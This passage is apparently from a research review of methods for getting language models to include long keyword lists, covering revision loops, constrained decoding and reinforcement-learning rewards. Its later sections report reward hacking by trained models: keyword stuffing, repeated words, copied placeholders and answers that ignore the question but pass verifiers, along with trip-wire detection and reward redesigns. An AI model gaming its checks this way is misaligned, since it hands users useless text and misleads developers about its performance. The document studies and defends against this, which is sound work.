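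It is unclear what these percentages measure, because Madaan and colleagues call them "coverage %" without defining the term. If they are average coverage rates, GPT-4's 15 percent means that its first drafts included, on average, fewer than four words from a list of 25, although Chi and colleagues later measured 96.1 percent for a newer GPT-4. If they are full-coverage rates, 15 percent would correspond to an average of about 93 percent, assuming independent misses, which is much more plausible. But the ChatGPT figures suggest average rates, since they are close to the averages of 44.1 percent without Self-Refine and 70.0 percent with it that Chi and colleagues found for a later version of that model. The table is good evidence that revision helped two of the models, but its percentages are not safe to compare with those in other papers.

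The results for this task also include no coherence score, even though the feedback prompt covers coherence, so they cannot show whether the revised sentences made more or less sense than the drafts.

A model also can't reliably identify missing keywords. The worked example in the rewriting prompt ends with "The cowboy catches the horse with a lasso and rides it" and states that no keyword is missing, although "animal" is. A counting program would have caught this, and running one takes almost no computation. Such outside checks can matter: on math problems, GPT-3.5 gained nothing from its own feedback but improved by 4.8 points when it received the result of an outside check on whether its answer was wrong.

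Some models cannot use feedback even when it is correct. Vicuna-13B, a small open model, often ignored feedback that the researchers had written for it and repeated the same output.

### Searching among several drafts

Self-Refine revises a single draft repeatedly, so a poor rewrite in the first round affects all the later ones. THOUGHTSCULPT, the method of Chi and colleagues, writes up to three revisions of a draft and can return to an earlier draft if the revisions are poor. The researchers tried two ways of choosing which draft to revise next. One, a greedy depth-first search, gives priority to the draft with the highest coverage. The other, Monte Carlo tree search, alternates between drafts that have scored well and drafts that have hardly been explored. It also writes a trial revision of a draft to estimate how promising that draft is.

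They compared both versions with step-by-step prompting, Self-Refine and Tree of Thoughts, an earlier search method that cannot revise its previous output. These are the average coverage rates on CommonGen-Hard:

| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting | 44.1% | 96.1% |
| Self-Refine | 70.0% | 98.5% |
| Tree of Thoughts | 54.8% | 98.8% |
| THOUGHTSCULPT, greedy | 79.6% | 99.1% |
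| THOUGHTSCULPT, Monte Carlo | 77.9% | 99.0% |

The five methods differ by up to 35 points with GPT-3.5 but by at most 3 points with GPT-4.

The greedy search had the highest coverage with both models. But Chi and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare the greedy and Monte Carlo outputs on appropriateness as well as coverage, with the option of rejecting both. GPT-4 chose the Monte Carlo outputs significantly more often.

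This is the most direct evidence from CommonGen-Hard that searching for coverage alone can produce worse text. It would be stronger with human judges, since GPT-4 both judged the texts and was one of the models that wrote them. The comparison leaves out Self-Refine and plain prompting, so it does not show whether either search wrote better sentences than a single attempt.

### CLEAR and the last percentage point

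*CLEAR* gets reviews of a text from two models, GPT-4o as the "expert" and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo as the "amateur". It then uses another prompt to contrast the two reviews and write a new one of at most 50 words, giving slightly more weight to the expert's. GPT-4o revises the text using this new review. The main results come from three such rounds.

The method reached 99.3 percent coverage. The scores it is compared with include 97.5 and 97.0 percent, as well as 96.1, 98.8, 99.1 and 99.0 percent. The last four almost certainly belong to step-by-step prompting, Tree of Thoughts, and the greedy and Monte Carlo versions of THOUGHTSCULPT, in that order, because they are identical to the GPT-4 figures that Chi and colleagues published for those methods.

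*CLEAR* states that every method used GPT-4o, but four of its results exactly match the older GPT-4 results, which suggests that it reused them. If so, its lead of 0.2 points over the greedy search may come from the newer model. Either way, the lead is tiny, amounting to one extra keyword in every 20 texts on lists of 25 words.

An error in the test could easily produce a gap of that size, as the paper's sample shows. The printed list has "animal slice" as a single entry, probably because of a missing comma. THOUGHTSCULPT's sentence mentions an animal on a path and a slice of watermelon, but the paper marks "animal slice" as missing. With the comma restored, the sentence covers the whole list.

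The sample also shows that a revision can raise coverage without fixing the odd parts of a text. The step-by-step version is a 92-word sentence about a city street, and it includes every keyword except "clip". CLEAR's version adds "a discarded pottery clip" to the dye and pineapple juice on the sidewalk. It changes nothing else, including the odd description of an animal that "sliced through the crowd".

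In the feedback prompt, reviewers are asked for a score based on coverage, the missing keywords and advice on how to include them. They are not asked whether the sentence makes sense, and they are told not to comment on its length.

The researchers also had GPT-4o rate the relevance and comprehensibility of CLEAR's output after different numbers of rounds. They report that each extra round, up to five, improved their method. But GPT-4o was rating text that it had written and helped to review. It also rated only CLEAR's output, so the ratings cannot show whether CLEAR's sentences are more sensible than the other methods' sentences.

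The evidence for CLEAR is stronger on cost and with weaker models. The researchers estimate that a CommonGen-Hard text costs $0.024 with CLEAR, $0.052 with Tree of Thoughts and $0.11 with THOUGHTSCULPT. With two Llama 3 models in place of the OpenAI ones, coverage was 41.7 percent for step-by-step prompting, 50.7 percent for THOUGHTSCULPT and 60.1 percent for CLEAR, and these gaps are too large for a missing comma to explain.

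### Splitting the list and merging the parts

Models include a few keywords much more reliably than many. *Control Large Language Models via Divide and Conquer* uses this by asking for a new sentence about the missing words instead of a revision of the whole text. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model writes a sentence from the full list.
2. The program removes the keywords that the sentence contains from the list.
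3. The model writes a new sentence from the remaining keywords and merges it with the text so far.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the list is empty or the loop reaches its limit.

On lists of 15 random keywords, LLaMA2-7b left out at least one word in about 96 percent of its ordinary attempts, but in only about 3 percent when it could use up to four rounds of splitting and merging. Discarding incomplete sentences and starting over helped much less, because the model had to include all 15 words in each new attempt.

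The method also worked on longer texts. For recipes with 15 required ingredients, it raised LLaMA2-7b's full-coverage rate from 5 to 98 percent and GPT-3.5's from 54 to 100 percent.

Merging is the risky step. For the baker story, the second request would contain only candle, ladder, letter and sing, and the model might write, "A boy on a ladder held up a candle and began to sing the words of a letter." The sentence is reasonable, but the boy has nothing to do with the baker, so a good merge would have to connect them or rewrite his part. The published procedure also crosses off keywords when they appear in the new sentence, before the merge, so it does not detect any that the merge drops. A final count on the merged text would catch them.

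Five volunteers rated 20 texts from the split-and-merge method and 20 from ordinary prompting. Average coherence was 4.88 out of 5 with the method and 4.94 without it, and both sets scored 5.0 for fluency and readability. These ratings are encouraging, but GPT-4o wrote the texts. The largest gains in coverage came from LLaMA2-7b, which probably needed more merges and was worse at writing them. The researchers warn that merging may harm coherence.

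### Steering the words during decoding

Revision works with any model that accepts a prompt. Between 2021 and 2023, researchers also developed methods that intervene in word selection while the model generates text. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If "ladder" remains improbable throughout a story about a baker, ordinary decoding will probably leave it out.

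NeuroLogic, the method of Lu and colleagues, keeps several partial sentences at each step, favoring those that are probable under the model and already contain more of the keywords. It can therefore keep a sentence that includes "ladder" early even if another is slightly more probable.

Qin, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *COLD Decoding*, adjust the whole sentence at once. Each position starts as a set of scores for every word in the vocabulary, so that it can lean toward "ladder" without yet being "ladder". An energy function, *E*, combines the requirements into one number, which is lower when the text is more fluent and closer to containing the keywords. The program repeats this update, typically 2,000 times:

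> new scores = old scores − *η* × gradient of *E* + random noise

The gradient measures how a small change in each score would affect the energy, and *η* sets the step size. The noise lets the program explore different sentences and shrinks over time. At the end, the program chooses a word for each position from the model's most probable candidates and the keywords.

*Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* (Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov, 2022) introduced MuCoLa, which works in a similar way but represents each position by a word's embedding, the list of numbers that the model uses for that word. After every step, MuCoLa moves each position to the nearest real word. Without this correction, most of the low-energy solutions in early experiments were garbled text. MuCoLa also treats each keyword as a threshold instead of a permanent preference. The penalty for a missing word grows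 until the word appears and then fades, so the program can go back to searching for probable text.

Qin and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues tested these methods on CommonGen's short lists. Perplexity is better when lower, and people rated fluency from 1 to 3:

| Method | Coverage | Perplexity | Human fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroLogic | 91.0% | 28.61 | 2.53 |
| COLD | 94.5% | 54.98 | 2.07 |
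| MuCoLa | 99.7% | 23.50 | 2.29 |

NeuroLogic has the lowest coverage and the highest human rating. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that COLD's higher coverage came with slightly less fluent language. They found a similar tradeoff in another task, where COLD had to write a sentence linking the beginning and end of a story. Removing the term that favors words from the ending raised the grammar rating from 4.17 to 4.54 out of 5, but lowered overall coherence from 2.83 to 2.69 because those words also helped connect the story.

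MuCoLa has the best perplexity of the three, but people rated its sentences below NeuroLogic's. This is probably because MuCoLa searches for text to which GPT2-XL assigns a high probability, and Kumar and colleagues also used GPT2-XL to calculate perplexity. The human ratings are better evidence of quality because MuCoLa was already optimizing what the perplexity score measures.

The coverage column is less reliable than it looks, and small differences in this table mean little. Qin and colleagues define coverage as the average share of keywords included. Kumar and colleagues repeat the same figures for NeuroLogic and COLD but define coverage as the share of texts that include every keyword. COLD's average of 4.24 keywords found implies lists of about 4.5 keywords. On lists of that length, NeuroLogic's average of 3.30 would be about 73 percent coverage, not 91, so the NeuroLogic figures may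 come from different lists. Kumar and colleagues also repeat the human ratings for NeuroLogic and COLD, so MuCoLa's rating probably came from different raters.

GeLaTo guarantees full coverage by pairing the language model with a simpler model that imitates it and can calculate the probability that the rest of the sentence will contain the missing keywords. For each possible next word, the decoder multiplies that probability by the language model's own probability for the word. If a word would leave no room for the remaining keywords, the product is zero and the decoder cannot choose it. People rated GeLaTo's sentences slightly better formed than those of an ordinary fine-tuned GPT-2, so forcing words in does not have to make a short sentence less fluent. Looking ahead probably helps because the earlier words can be chosen to lead up to a keyword. There is no comparable result for lists of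 20 to 30 words.

MuCoLa takes roughly 15 to 20 times as long as ordinary decoding. All of these methods also need access to the model's probabilities, and *Control Large Language Models via Divide and Conquer* notes that this makes them unsuitable for models that can be reached only through prompts. Many of the strongest models can be reached only that way, which may be why later work on long lists has relied mostly on prompting and revision.

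Both approaches are also less necessary with newer models. In Arize's 2026 rerun of IFScale, the newest models covered all 500 keywords without a revision loop or forced decoding. Decoding research has continued, but the methods compared in *Reward-Weighted Sampling* differed mainly in perplexity, not in coverage.

### What a coverage-only stopping rule selects

Revision loops, searches and repeated sampling all produce several texts and keep one. If coverage is the only criterion, texts stuffed with keywords have an advantage, which grows with the length of the keyword list.

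Suppose a model writes 100 drafts. Five are stuffed with keywords and contain the whole list. The other 95 are proper texts, and only some of them contain the whole list.

| Share of proper texts that are complete | Complete proper texts | Complete stuffed texts | Stuffed share of complete texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76 | 5 | 6% |
| 20% | 19 | 5 | 21% |
| 1% | 0.95 | 5 | 84% |

The model stuffs keywords equally often in all three rows, but the list becomes harder to cover without stuffing, so the filter discards more of the proper texts. With a very long list, a system that keeps sampling until it finds full coverage could return mostly nonsense, even though the model rarely writes it.

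A better rule is to stop only when a text has every keyword and passes a coherence check. If several texts pass, the system should keep the most coherent one. If none passes within the round limit, the system should usually return a good text with a list of the missing words rather than one stuffed with keywords. In the baker story, this rule would reject the sentence about the candle, the ladder and the letter, and give the model a chance to write the version with the neighbor.

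The coherence check also needs protection, because MuCoLa's perplexity suggests that a score can become too favorable when a method searches for text that does well on it. If a judge model chooses among the drafts, a different judge, or preferably a person, should rate the final texts.

When two methods both cover about 99 percent of the keywords, a tester should compare them on coherence, cost and the share of texts that people accept. Another tenth of a point of coverage may only mean that a method inserted a few more keywords where they don't fit.

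## What happens when coverage becomes the training reward

Training with coverage as the reward changes the model, so a kind of keyword stuffing that it produced once by chance can become its usual way of answering. A revision loop or a search can also return a text stuffed with keywords, but the next request starts from the same model.

### The arithmetic of four attempts

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a common algorithm for verifier-reward training, the kind of reinforcement learning in which verifiers supply the reward. The model writes several texts for the same prompt, a verifier gives each one a reward, and the program converts the rewards into advantages:

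> advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then makes texts with a positive advantage more likely and texts with a negative advantage less likely. A larger advantage, positive or negative, causes a larger change.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at the 20-keyword list from the baker story. It writes the bare list (text B), the story (text A) and two weaker stories. The table shows each attempt's advantage under a graded reward equal to the coverage rate, and under a reward that is 1 for full coverage and 0 otherwise.

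| Attempt | Keywords | Graded reward | Advantage | Full-coverage reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare list | 20 of 20 | 1.00 | +1.57 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Baker story | 16 of 20 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Weaker story | 15 of 20 | 0.75 | −0.39 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Weakest story | 13 of 20 | 0.65 | −1.18 | 0 | −0.58 |

Under the graded reward, the average is 0.80 and the standard deviation is about 0.13. The baker story is the best coherent text, but its reward equals the average, so its advantage is zero and training does not directly reinforce it. Its probability can still fall, because the probabilities of all possible texts add up to 1 and a more likely list leaves less for the others.

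The baker story's advantage depends on the other texts in the group. If the fourth attempt is a story with 14 keywords instead of the list, the baker story gets +1.34, and training improves coverage as the developer intended. If the model writes the list twice, alongside the baker story and the story with 15 keywords, the baker story gets −0.77. Once all four attempts are lists, they all get a perfect score, so every advantage is zero and the reward doesn't push the model back towards stories.

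A capable model told to write a story may never produce a bare list, and training cannot reward a text the model never writes. But the model can also reach full coverage in small steps. Pasting even one missing word onto the end of the baker story raises its reward from 0.80 to 0.85. With "Candle, ladder, letter, sing" pasted on, the story scores 1.00, so it would earn the same +1.57 as the list if it took the list's place.

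### Graded rewards and full-coverage rewards

Rewarding only full coverage is worse for the baker story, which now gets the same negative advantage as a story with 13 keywords. The model also learns nothing from many groups, because all four rewards are zero in a group without a complete text.

This becomes common with long keyword lists. In the earlier calculation, a model with a 0.95 chance of including each of 100 keywords completed only about 0.6 percent of its texts. If it makes 16 attempts per prompt, about 91 percent of the groups contain no complete text, and the model learns nothing from them. If one attempt in such a group is instead a copy of the keyword list, the copy gets an advantage of +3.87 and each of the 15 proper texts gets −0.26. Under the graded reward, the copy would typically get about +1.9, and the better proper texts would also get positive advantages.

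In *IFDecorator*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) ran into the problem of prompts on which the model never succeeds. They trained models on instructions with several constraints and gave a reward only if an answer met all of them. Before training, they had a model try each instruction eight times, then kept the 7,324 instructions it sometimes followed and dropped the 10,772 it never did. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 83.7 percent on a test of instruction following when trained without the dropped instructions, and 79.1 percent when trained with them.

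A graded reward is therefore the better starting point for long lists, but because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, small differences in coverage can produce large advantages. If one text has all 20 keywords and the other three have 19 each, the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58, the same as in the full-coverage column above. Training can still push a model that already covers 95 percent of its keywords strongly towards any text that includes the last one, even if the keyword fits awkwardly.

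### Copied keywords on CommonGen

In the most direct published case, Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022) trained T5-base, a small model with 220 million parameters, on CommonGen in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*. They started from either the plain pretrained model or a version that had first learned from CommonGen's human sentences. In early experiments, the plain model learned to increase its reward by repeating the keywords from the prompt. The researchers did not see this in the other version.

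Their six rewards were ROUGE-1, an average of three ROUGE scores, METEOR, SPICE, CIDEr (another score for captions) and a mix of SPICE and CIDEr. None was the coverage rate. All six compare the output with human reference sentences, so copying keywords directly raises ROUGE and METEOR scores. In the earlier example, a bare list of four keywords scored about 0.47 on ROUGE-1. The T5 model trained on human sentences averaged 0.503 on the development set, so writing real sentences gained it very little over copying. With coverage as the reward, the list would get the maximum score of 1.00.

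The next table gives test results for models trained with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates advantages with a second network instead of a group of attempts. The SPICE scores are on the same scale as the earlier CommonGen scores, where T5-Large got 28.86.

| Training of T5-base | Coverage | SPICE |
|---|---|---|
| None on this task | 91.1% | 11.5 |
| Reinforcement with ROUGE-1 | 88.5% | 15.7 |
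| Reinforcement with METEOR | 79.7% | 16.1 |
| Human sentences | 94.5% | 29.9 |
| Human sentences, then ROUGE-1 | 96.4% | 28.8 |
| Human sentences, then METEOR | 97.7% | 29.5 |

The second and third rows show scores after the researchers added a penalty for copying the prompt, so they probably understate the original problem. Ramamurthy and colleagues report that, even with the penalty, models not first trained on human sentences continued to hack their rewards. On the development set, the plain model trained with ROUGE-1 scored 0.537 on that measure, while the model trained only on human sentences scored 0.503. A developer who watched only the reward would therefore have picked the plain model, even though its SPICE score was much worse, at 31.8 compared with 44.3. (SPICE scores are higher throughout on the development set.)

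Before any training on the task, the plain model covered 91.1 percent of the keywords but had a SPICE score of only 11.5 (first row), probably because it was mostly echoing its input. Reinforcement would then have rewarded this copying, which may explain why the model went wrong.

The researchers point to a second cause. Like many others, they subtract a penalty from the reward when the model drifts away from its starting point:

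> adjusted reward = reward − *β* × distance from the starting model

The distance measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty usually helps keep the text natural. But if the starting model cannot do the task, the penalty keeps the trained model's output close to nonsense. Starting from a model trained on human sentences fixes both problems, because such a model rarely copies the list and the penalty keeps its output close to ordinary sentences.

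Three crowd workers rated each text for quality and fluency. On CommonGen, reinforcement learning after training on human sentences improved the automatic scores overall, but without a corresponding improvement in the human ratings. The rise in coverage from 94.5 to 97.7 percent may therefore have made no noticeable difference to readers. Ramamurthy and colleagues suggest that such disagreements may come from reward hacking that the automatic scores don't detect.

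### Tülu 3 and the sum of constraints

Later work replaced comparison with reference sentences by verifiers. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, took ordinary requests, such as questions and writing tasks, and added several constraints that a program can check. They trained models with GRPO and this reward:

> reward = sum over all constraints of (1 if met, 0 if not) × multiplier × weight

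If each constraint checks for one keyword and all the weights are equal, the sum is a count of the keywords found. Dividing it by the length of the list would give the coverage rate, but this step is unnecessary with GRPO because rewards of 20, 16, 15 and 13 give the same advantages as 1.00, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.65.

The wording of the prompt affects whether a model is rewarded for partial coverage. A developer can write 20 constraints with one keyword each, or one constraint that lists all 20 keywords. The verifier for a single constraint normally passes only if every word is present, so the second version rewards only full coverage.

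The researchers started from a version of Tülu 3 8B, an open model, that had already learned from pairs of better and worse answers. They tested it before and after training on several benchmarks:

- IFEval has 25 types of checkable constraint, including required keywords, length and format. All 25 were also part of the training.
- IFBench has 58 types that the training left out.
- AlpacaEval 2 uses a judge model to compare answers to ordinary requests with those of another model.
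- GSM8K tests school mathematics, and MMLU tests knowledge.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFEval, keyword constraints only | 79.3 | 95.4 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| MMLU | 68.7 | 66.4 |

The training works for the constraints it rewards. Failures on keyword constraints fell from 20.7 to 4.6 percent. Training on keywords seems to matter, because leaving out keyword or length constraints lowered the IFEval score more than leaving out rules on capitals or format.

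The model lost more than a third of its score on AlpacaEval 2. That benchmark does not score the constraints used in training, so the drop is good evidence that training on verifier rewards can make ordinary answers less appealing to a judge. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the harm to other benchmarks as slight, which fits GSM8K and MMLU but understates the drop on AlpacaEval 2.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about keyword stuffing. Most of the training constraints cover other things, such as paragraph counts, punctuation, repeated letters and copying parts of the prompt, and the experiment cannot separate their effects from those of the keywords. A model could also lose on AlpacaEval 2 because its answers had become plain or thin, even with no stray keywords in them.

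In a second, more relevant comparison, the researchers removed the constraints from the IFEval and IFBench prompts and asked GPT-4.1 to rate how well each answer dealt with the remaining request. On both sets of prompts, it rated the model higher before the training than after. Some of that loss may be unavoidable. If a prompt requires each word to begin with the next letter of the alphabet, even an excellent answer will look strange to a judge that hasn't seen the rule. But Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, also found better constraint scores and worse answers in all five of their model settings, so the finding does not depend on one model family or one judge.

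The clearest sign of keyword stuffing is a single answer that the researchers print. The prompt is a mathematics problem about a flower shop. It asks how far the shop should cut its price to earn the most profit, and adds four constraints:

- use the word "interview" at least five times
- write at least 972 words
- include the keywords "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder"
- highlight at least six sections

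The model answered by repeating those five words in bold over and over. It did not mention flowers or a price. (The best price cut is 19.6 yuan, and the reward would have been the same with or without it.)

This output works like text B but is adapted to more rules. Repetition could bring the list up to the minimum length and supply the five uses of "interview" and the highlighted sections. Adding more rules that a program can check did not force the model to write sensibly, because repetitive nonsense could satisfy them all. The researchers chose the example to show an over-trained model, so it proves that this can happen but not how often.

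### Shortcuts in IFDecorator

Guo and colleagues collected more examples while training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. They describe four kinds of shortcut:

- **Copied format markers.** The prompt asks for a title in double angle brackets, and the model writes the word "title" there instead of a real one.
- **Dummy lists.** The answer has the required number of items, but the items have no content.
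- **Repetition.** The model repeats a letter or word until it reaches the required count.
- **Copied section markers.** The model copies the labels that should separate the parts of an answer and writes nothing useful between them.

In one of their printed cases, the prompt asks how different ligands, the molecules or ions attached to a metal atom, affect the behavior of certain compounds under light. It also asks for a comparative table and requires the keyword "assistant". The model's answer has no table and gives no information about any ligand, but it uses "assistant" eight times, in sentences such as "assistant is a very helpful resource for chemical studies".

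This is harder to detect than the flower-shop answer because many of the sentences are almost grammatical and mention the right subject. One use of the keyword was enough to meet the constraint, so the extra repetitions did not help. The model may have learned to repeat words because other training prompts require a word to appear many times, or repetition may have been an easy way to fill four paragraphs.

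The same thing happens in some prompts without a keyword constraint. When asked for the sentiment of a review of a closed restaurant, the model filled its answer with "ITALIC TEXT", copied from the formatting instruction. When asked about a basketball team, it repeated the placeholder "[author]" throughout its answer because the prompt required placeholders and gave that one as an example. Verifiers cannot tell a copied example from an answer the model wrote itself.

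Starting with a model that already writes well probably makes hacking slower or less likely, but it does not rule it out when the constraints are hard and the reward does not measure content. In the CommonGen experiments, a model that had already learned to write proper sentences did not start to copy its keywords. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Tülu 3 8B could both write sensible answers before their training, and both produced nonsense after it. Guo and colleagues also found high rates of hacking when they penalized drift from the starting model.

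To measure how often the model took a shortcut, they wrote a set of trap instructions, which they call trip wires. The test has three steps:

1. The researchers write an instruction that is easy to satisfy with a shortcut, such as the request for a title in angle brackets.
2. They list the patterns that would give the shortcut away, such as the literal word "title" between the brackets.
3. A program checks the model's answer for these patterns. The hack rate is the share of trap instructions on which the answer matches at least one.

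The trap results do not affect the reward. If they did, the model could learn to avoid the listed patterns and find other shortcuts, and the hack rate would fall even though the answers had not improved.

Guo and colleagues report that the hack rate peaked at 65.7 percent during training when simple checking scripts supplied the whole reward. They also report that the rate fell from 14.5 to 7.6 percent with an added check on whether the answer fulfills the intent of the request. Without that check, a model scored 90.0 percent on IFEval despite a high hack rate, so the hacking was not visible in its benchmark score.

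The traps find only the shortcuts someone has thought of. A program could easily flag a copied placeholder, but the run-on sentence about the candle and the ladder (text C) has no fixed pattern to search for. The hack rate is useful as a warning sign, but a low rate does not prove that the answers are good.

A developer who trains on keyword coverage can build similar traps. One script could flag any text with more than five keywords in a row or with all the keywords in list order. Another could flag a last sentence made up entirely of keywords. The developer can also record average keyword density at regular intervals, because a steady rise in both coverage and density may mean that the model is packing in keywords instead of learning to use them. Like the trip wires, these measures should stay out of the reward.

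## Reward designs that protect coherence

Trip wires and density records can show that a model has started stuffing keywords, but training keeps encouraging this until the reward changes. Researchers have tried remedies ranging from a fixed penalty for copying the prompt to a bonus for answers that would look natural without the constraints. Most of these remedies block one shortcut but leave another available or create a new one.

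### A penalty for copying the prompt

In their CommonGen experiments, Ramamurthy and colleagues subtracted 1 from the reward when the output shared word sequences with the prompt:

> reward = score against the reference sentences − (1 if the text repeats a sequence from the prompt, otherwise 0)

ROUGE and METEOR scores run from 0 to 1, so under either of them a copied list ends up with zero or less.

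Choosing how long a repeated sequence must be to trigger the penalty is difficult. Single words are too short, because every correct answer repeats the keywords in the prompt. Penalizing repeated pairs of words avoids this problem, but it catches only keywords that stand next to each other in their original order. If the list is dog, frisbee, catch, throw, then "dog and frisbee and catch and throw" repeats none of its pairs. The researchers do not state which length they used. Since models that had not first learned from human sentences kept hacking the reward despite the penalty, it is at best a simple first filter.

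### Adding a fluency score

*Constrained Text Generation with Global Guidance* rewards several qualities at once:

> reward = *w*₁ × fluency + *w*₂ × common sense + *w*₃ × coverage rate + *w*₄ × length score

All four scores run from 0 to 1. The fluency score is based on perplexity under GPT-2, and lower perplexity is meant to earn a higher score. The printed formula gives the highest score to the least fluent text, which is almost certainly a misprint. The common-sense score works the same way but uses a GPT-2 further trained on ConceptNet's everyday facts, which raised its accuracy on a test of common-sense judgment from 76 to 83 percent. The length score is twice the number of keywords divided by the number of words in the text, capped at 1.

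During training, coverage had a weight of 200, either fluency or common sense had a weight of 20, and length had a weight of zero. The researchers used the length score only afterwards, to choose among candidate sentences. These are the results on CommonGen without that extra selection:

| Reward | Coverage | Perplexity | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (human sentences only) | 88.68% | 79.67 | 30.0 |
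| Coverage only | 91.49% | 94.72 | 30.6 |
| Common sense only | 88.60% | 80.92 | 30.0 |
| Coverage and common sense | 90.52% | 81.23 | 30.8 |

The combined reward kept about two thirds of the gain in coverage with only a tenth of the rise in perplexity. But the model was trained for only one pass through the data, at a thousandth of the earlier learning rate, so it had little opportunity to learn shortcuts.

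With longer training it might have found one, because high coverage can make up for nonsense in a weighted sum. Suppose the bare list (text B) scores 0 for common sense and the baker story (text A) scores a perfect 1. The list's reward is 200 × 1.00 + 20 × 0 = 200, which still beats the story's 200 × 0.80 + 20 × 1 = 180. The story would win only if the weight on common sense were above 40. With only four keywords, the weight would have to be above 50, because a single missing word would lower the coverage score by a quarter.

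Turning on the length score would make this worse. The bare list gets 1.00 for length, the run-on sentence (text C) gets 0.80 and the story gets 0.50, because the score is higher for texts with no more than two words per keyword. In a keyword-coverage test, the shortest text with full marks is the one the developer wants to exclude. Length penalties make more sense when a model can raise its score by writing too much. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) trained a model to name emotions, and the model learned to list many of them because each extra word was another chance to match the correct answer. To counter this, the paper multiplied the matching score by a penalty on the number of words.

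### Multiplying coverage by a coherence verdict

A product prevents coverage from making up for nonsense:

> reward = coverage rate × verdict

The verdict is 1 if a judge model rates the text as coherent and 0 otherwise. The next table applies this to the four attempts from the earlier GRPO example, assuming the judge rates all four correctly.

| Attempt | Coverage | Advantage, coverage only | Reward with verdict | Advantage with verdict |
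|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare list | 1.00 | +1.57 | 0 | −1.71 |
| Baker story | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | +0.78 |
| Weaker story | 0.75 | −0.39 | 0.75 | +0.62 |
| Weakest story | 0.65 | −1.18 | 0.65 | +0.31 |

Training now discourages the list and encourages all three stories, the most complete one most strongly. Even the weakest story gets a positive advantage, because the list's zero lowers the average to 0.55. This should change once the model stops writing lists, because stories will then be compared only with one another, and a story with 13 keywords will again be below average.

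Multiplying coverage by the judge's verdict protects coherence only if the judge reliably rejects stuffed texts. A stuffed text with every keyword earns 1.00 whenever the judge wrongly accepts it, while an honest story with 80 percent coverage earns 0.80. If the judge always accepts the honest story, stuffing earns a higher average reward once the judge accepts more than 80 percent of stuffed texts, which few judges do. But if the list is so long that honest texts cover only 30 percent of it, that threshold drops to 30 percent. Long lists therefore need a stricter judge, particularly early in training, when honest coverage is lowest.

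Training can also reinforce flaws that the judge overlooks. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that when a small story-writing model, Qwen3-4B, was rewarded with a judge's scores, its repetition score rose from 11.51 to 13.58 and stray symbols appeared in its stories. In one, a reporter "had covered small-town oddities for", followed by two underscores, a plus sign and a hash. The paper's own method, which compares texts in pairs and trains in stages, lowered the repetition score to 7.52. A developer who multiplies coverage by a judge's verdict should therefore track repetition separately.

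### Checking the intent of the request

Guo and colleagues use a stricter version of the same idea. Their judge model works out what the instruction is really asking for and decides whether the answer provides it. The answer earns 1 only if it passes this intent check and every other check, and 0 otherwise:

> reward = intent check AND all scripts AND all written criteria

The scripts check things like length and keywords, and the criteria are questions about style and coherence for the judge.

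Weaker judging gave worse results. Replacing the checklist of specific questions with one general question lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's IFEval score from 83.7 to 79.5 percent and its average on 12 tests of general ability from 67.2 to 64.0. Using a 7-billion-parameter judge instead of a 32-billion one still greatly reduced hacking, but the general average fell to 64.7, below the model's 67.0 before any of this training.

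For a long keyword list, this rule has the same weakness as a full-coverage reward. The bare list fails the intent check and the three stories fail the keyword check, so all four attempts earn zero. Guo and colleagues drop the hardest instructions, which could remove most lists with hundreds of words. Keeping the intent check but replacing the keyword script with the coverage rate would make the rule the same as the product above.

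The check also leaves some hacking in place, as the trap instructions showed.

### Adding a preference reward

A preference reward model is a language model trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Pyatkin and colleagues combined one with their verifiers. If *V* is the verifier reward and *S* is the preference model's score, the final reward is:

- *V* + 1 if *V* is above 0 and *S* is above 7
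- *V* − 0.5 if *V* is above 0 and *S* is 7 or less
- *V* if *V* is 0 or less

They chose 7 because it is roughly the preference model's average score. The results for Tülu 3 8B were:

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Verifiers only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Verifiers and preference model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The added reward prevented most of the loss on AlpacaEval 2, but the model kept just under half of the gain on IFEval and about a quarter of the gain on IFBench. Some of this difference may come from the length of training, since the combined run stopped after 1,100 steps and the researchers describe 2,000 as typical.

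Guo and colleagues object that mixing the two rewards trades one ability for another without removing the cause of the hacking. The objection fits these numbers, but the group's own intent check also seems to involve a tradeoff, since it lowered the IFEval score from 90.0 to 83.7 percent if both figures use the same scoring. Any remedy that works can be expected to lower the score somewhat, because part of the higher score came from the shortcuts.

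The scale of *V* matters when this formula is applied to keywords. If *V* is the coverage rate, the bare list earns 1.00 − 0.5 = 0.50 and the baker story earns 0.80 + 1 = 1.80. If *V* is the sum researchers usually use, with one point per keyword, the list earns 20 − 0.5 = 19.5 and the story earns 16 + 1 = 17. The preference model can change the reward by only 1.5 points, so a stuffed text scores higher than a good one if it has at least two more keywords. Dividing the sum by the number of keywords required solves this.

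There is also some evidence from CommonGen. Ramamurthy and colleagues asked crowd workers to compare 417 pairs of sentences, trained a preference model on the answers and used it as the reward. In a new comparison, people preferred sentences from the model trained with this reward in 682 cases and sentences from a model trained with METEOR in 587, a statistically significant but small advantage of 54 percent to 46.

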